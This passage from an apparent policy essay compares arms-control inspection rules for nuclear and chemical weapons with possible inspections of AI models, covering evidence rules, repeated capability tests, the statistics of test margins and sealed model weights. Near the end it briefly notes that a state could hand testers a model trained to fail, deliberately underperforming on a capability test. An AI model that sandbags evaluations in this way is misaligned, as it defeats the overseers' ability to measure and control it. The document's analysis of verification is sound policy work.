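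The test-ban treaty also requires a request for an inspection to be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical information that a state has lawfully collected by its own means. This rule makes accusations easier to check, but a similar rule for AI would exclude a whistleblower's account, which may be the best evidence of a secret data centre.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the accused state has 48 hours to comment on the inspectors' draft report and identify information that it considers unrelated and wants kept private. Inspectors who disagree can attach their own observations. The treaty's council then judges both the accused and the accuser, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a separate step, states can recommend penalties or take the matter to the United Nations. These rules separate findings, judgment and penalties more clearly than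 the Security Council did with Iraq. However, nobody has used them in a real dispute, because the treaty has never taken effect. The United States and China are among the countries that have not ratified it.

### Repeating a capability test

AI inspectors could check a disputed finding by repeating the test, which the inspectors in North Korea could not do. Once operators unload a reactor without keeping track of the fuel rods, inspectors cannot reconstruct its history by inspecting it again. If inspectors preserve a model's weights, other teams can run the same test months later and use a fingerprint of the weights to prove that it is the same model.

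Someone would have to keep those weights safe, and a state would not want to give a copy to its accuser. One possible compromise would follow North Korea's inspection agreement, which allowed the agency to examine sensitive design information inside the country, as long as the information remained available for further examination. A state could keep a sealed copy of a disputed model at home while inspectors from several countries repeated the test there.

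Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck. Suppose a treaty bans any model that succeeds in more than half of its attempts at a fixed set of 50 hacking tasks, and an American model solves 27 of them (54%). With one attempt at each task, chance alone could move the score by about 14 percentage points either way. With 100 attempts at each, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. If the score is still 54%, the United States can no longer attribute the first result to chance.

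The accused state can still object that the 50 tasks are a poor measure of hacking ability, or that the inspectors gave the model better tools than any real attacker would have. Repeating the same tasks would not resolve either objection. Experts would have to decide which test conditions count, as they did with the range of Iraq's missile. Since the limit applies to what the model can do, a sensible rule would be to accept the best score that a second team can reproduce. The accused state could then check the method, but it would also learn the inspectors' techniques and could prepare its next model for them.

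A dispute over a test that finds nothing is harder to settle by repeating the test, because the model may underperform every time or every team may miss the same ability. Treating a refusal of inspection as a breach, as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea, would not help if the state admits the testers but gives them a model it has trained to fail.

Physical evidence also helps inspectors learn about the past. Uranium particles at undeclared sites raised questions about work that Iran may have done more than 15 years earlier. Testing an AI model that a state has kept does not reveal whether the state built a stronger one and deleted it. To find that out, inspectors would need reliable records of what the state's chips had computed.

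A break in inspections would do more damage for AI than for uranium, because model weights can be copied while the originals stay in place. If inspectors return to Iran and find all 441 kg of highly enriched uranium, they can be fairly confident that none of it went into a bomb. Finding a model's weights still in a data centre after 18 months would not rule out that someone had copied them.
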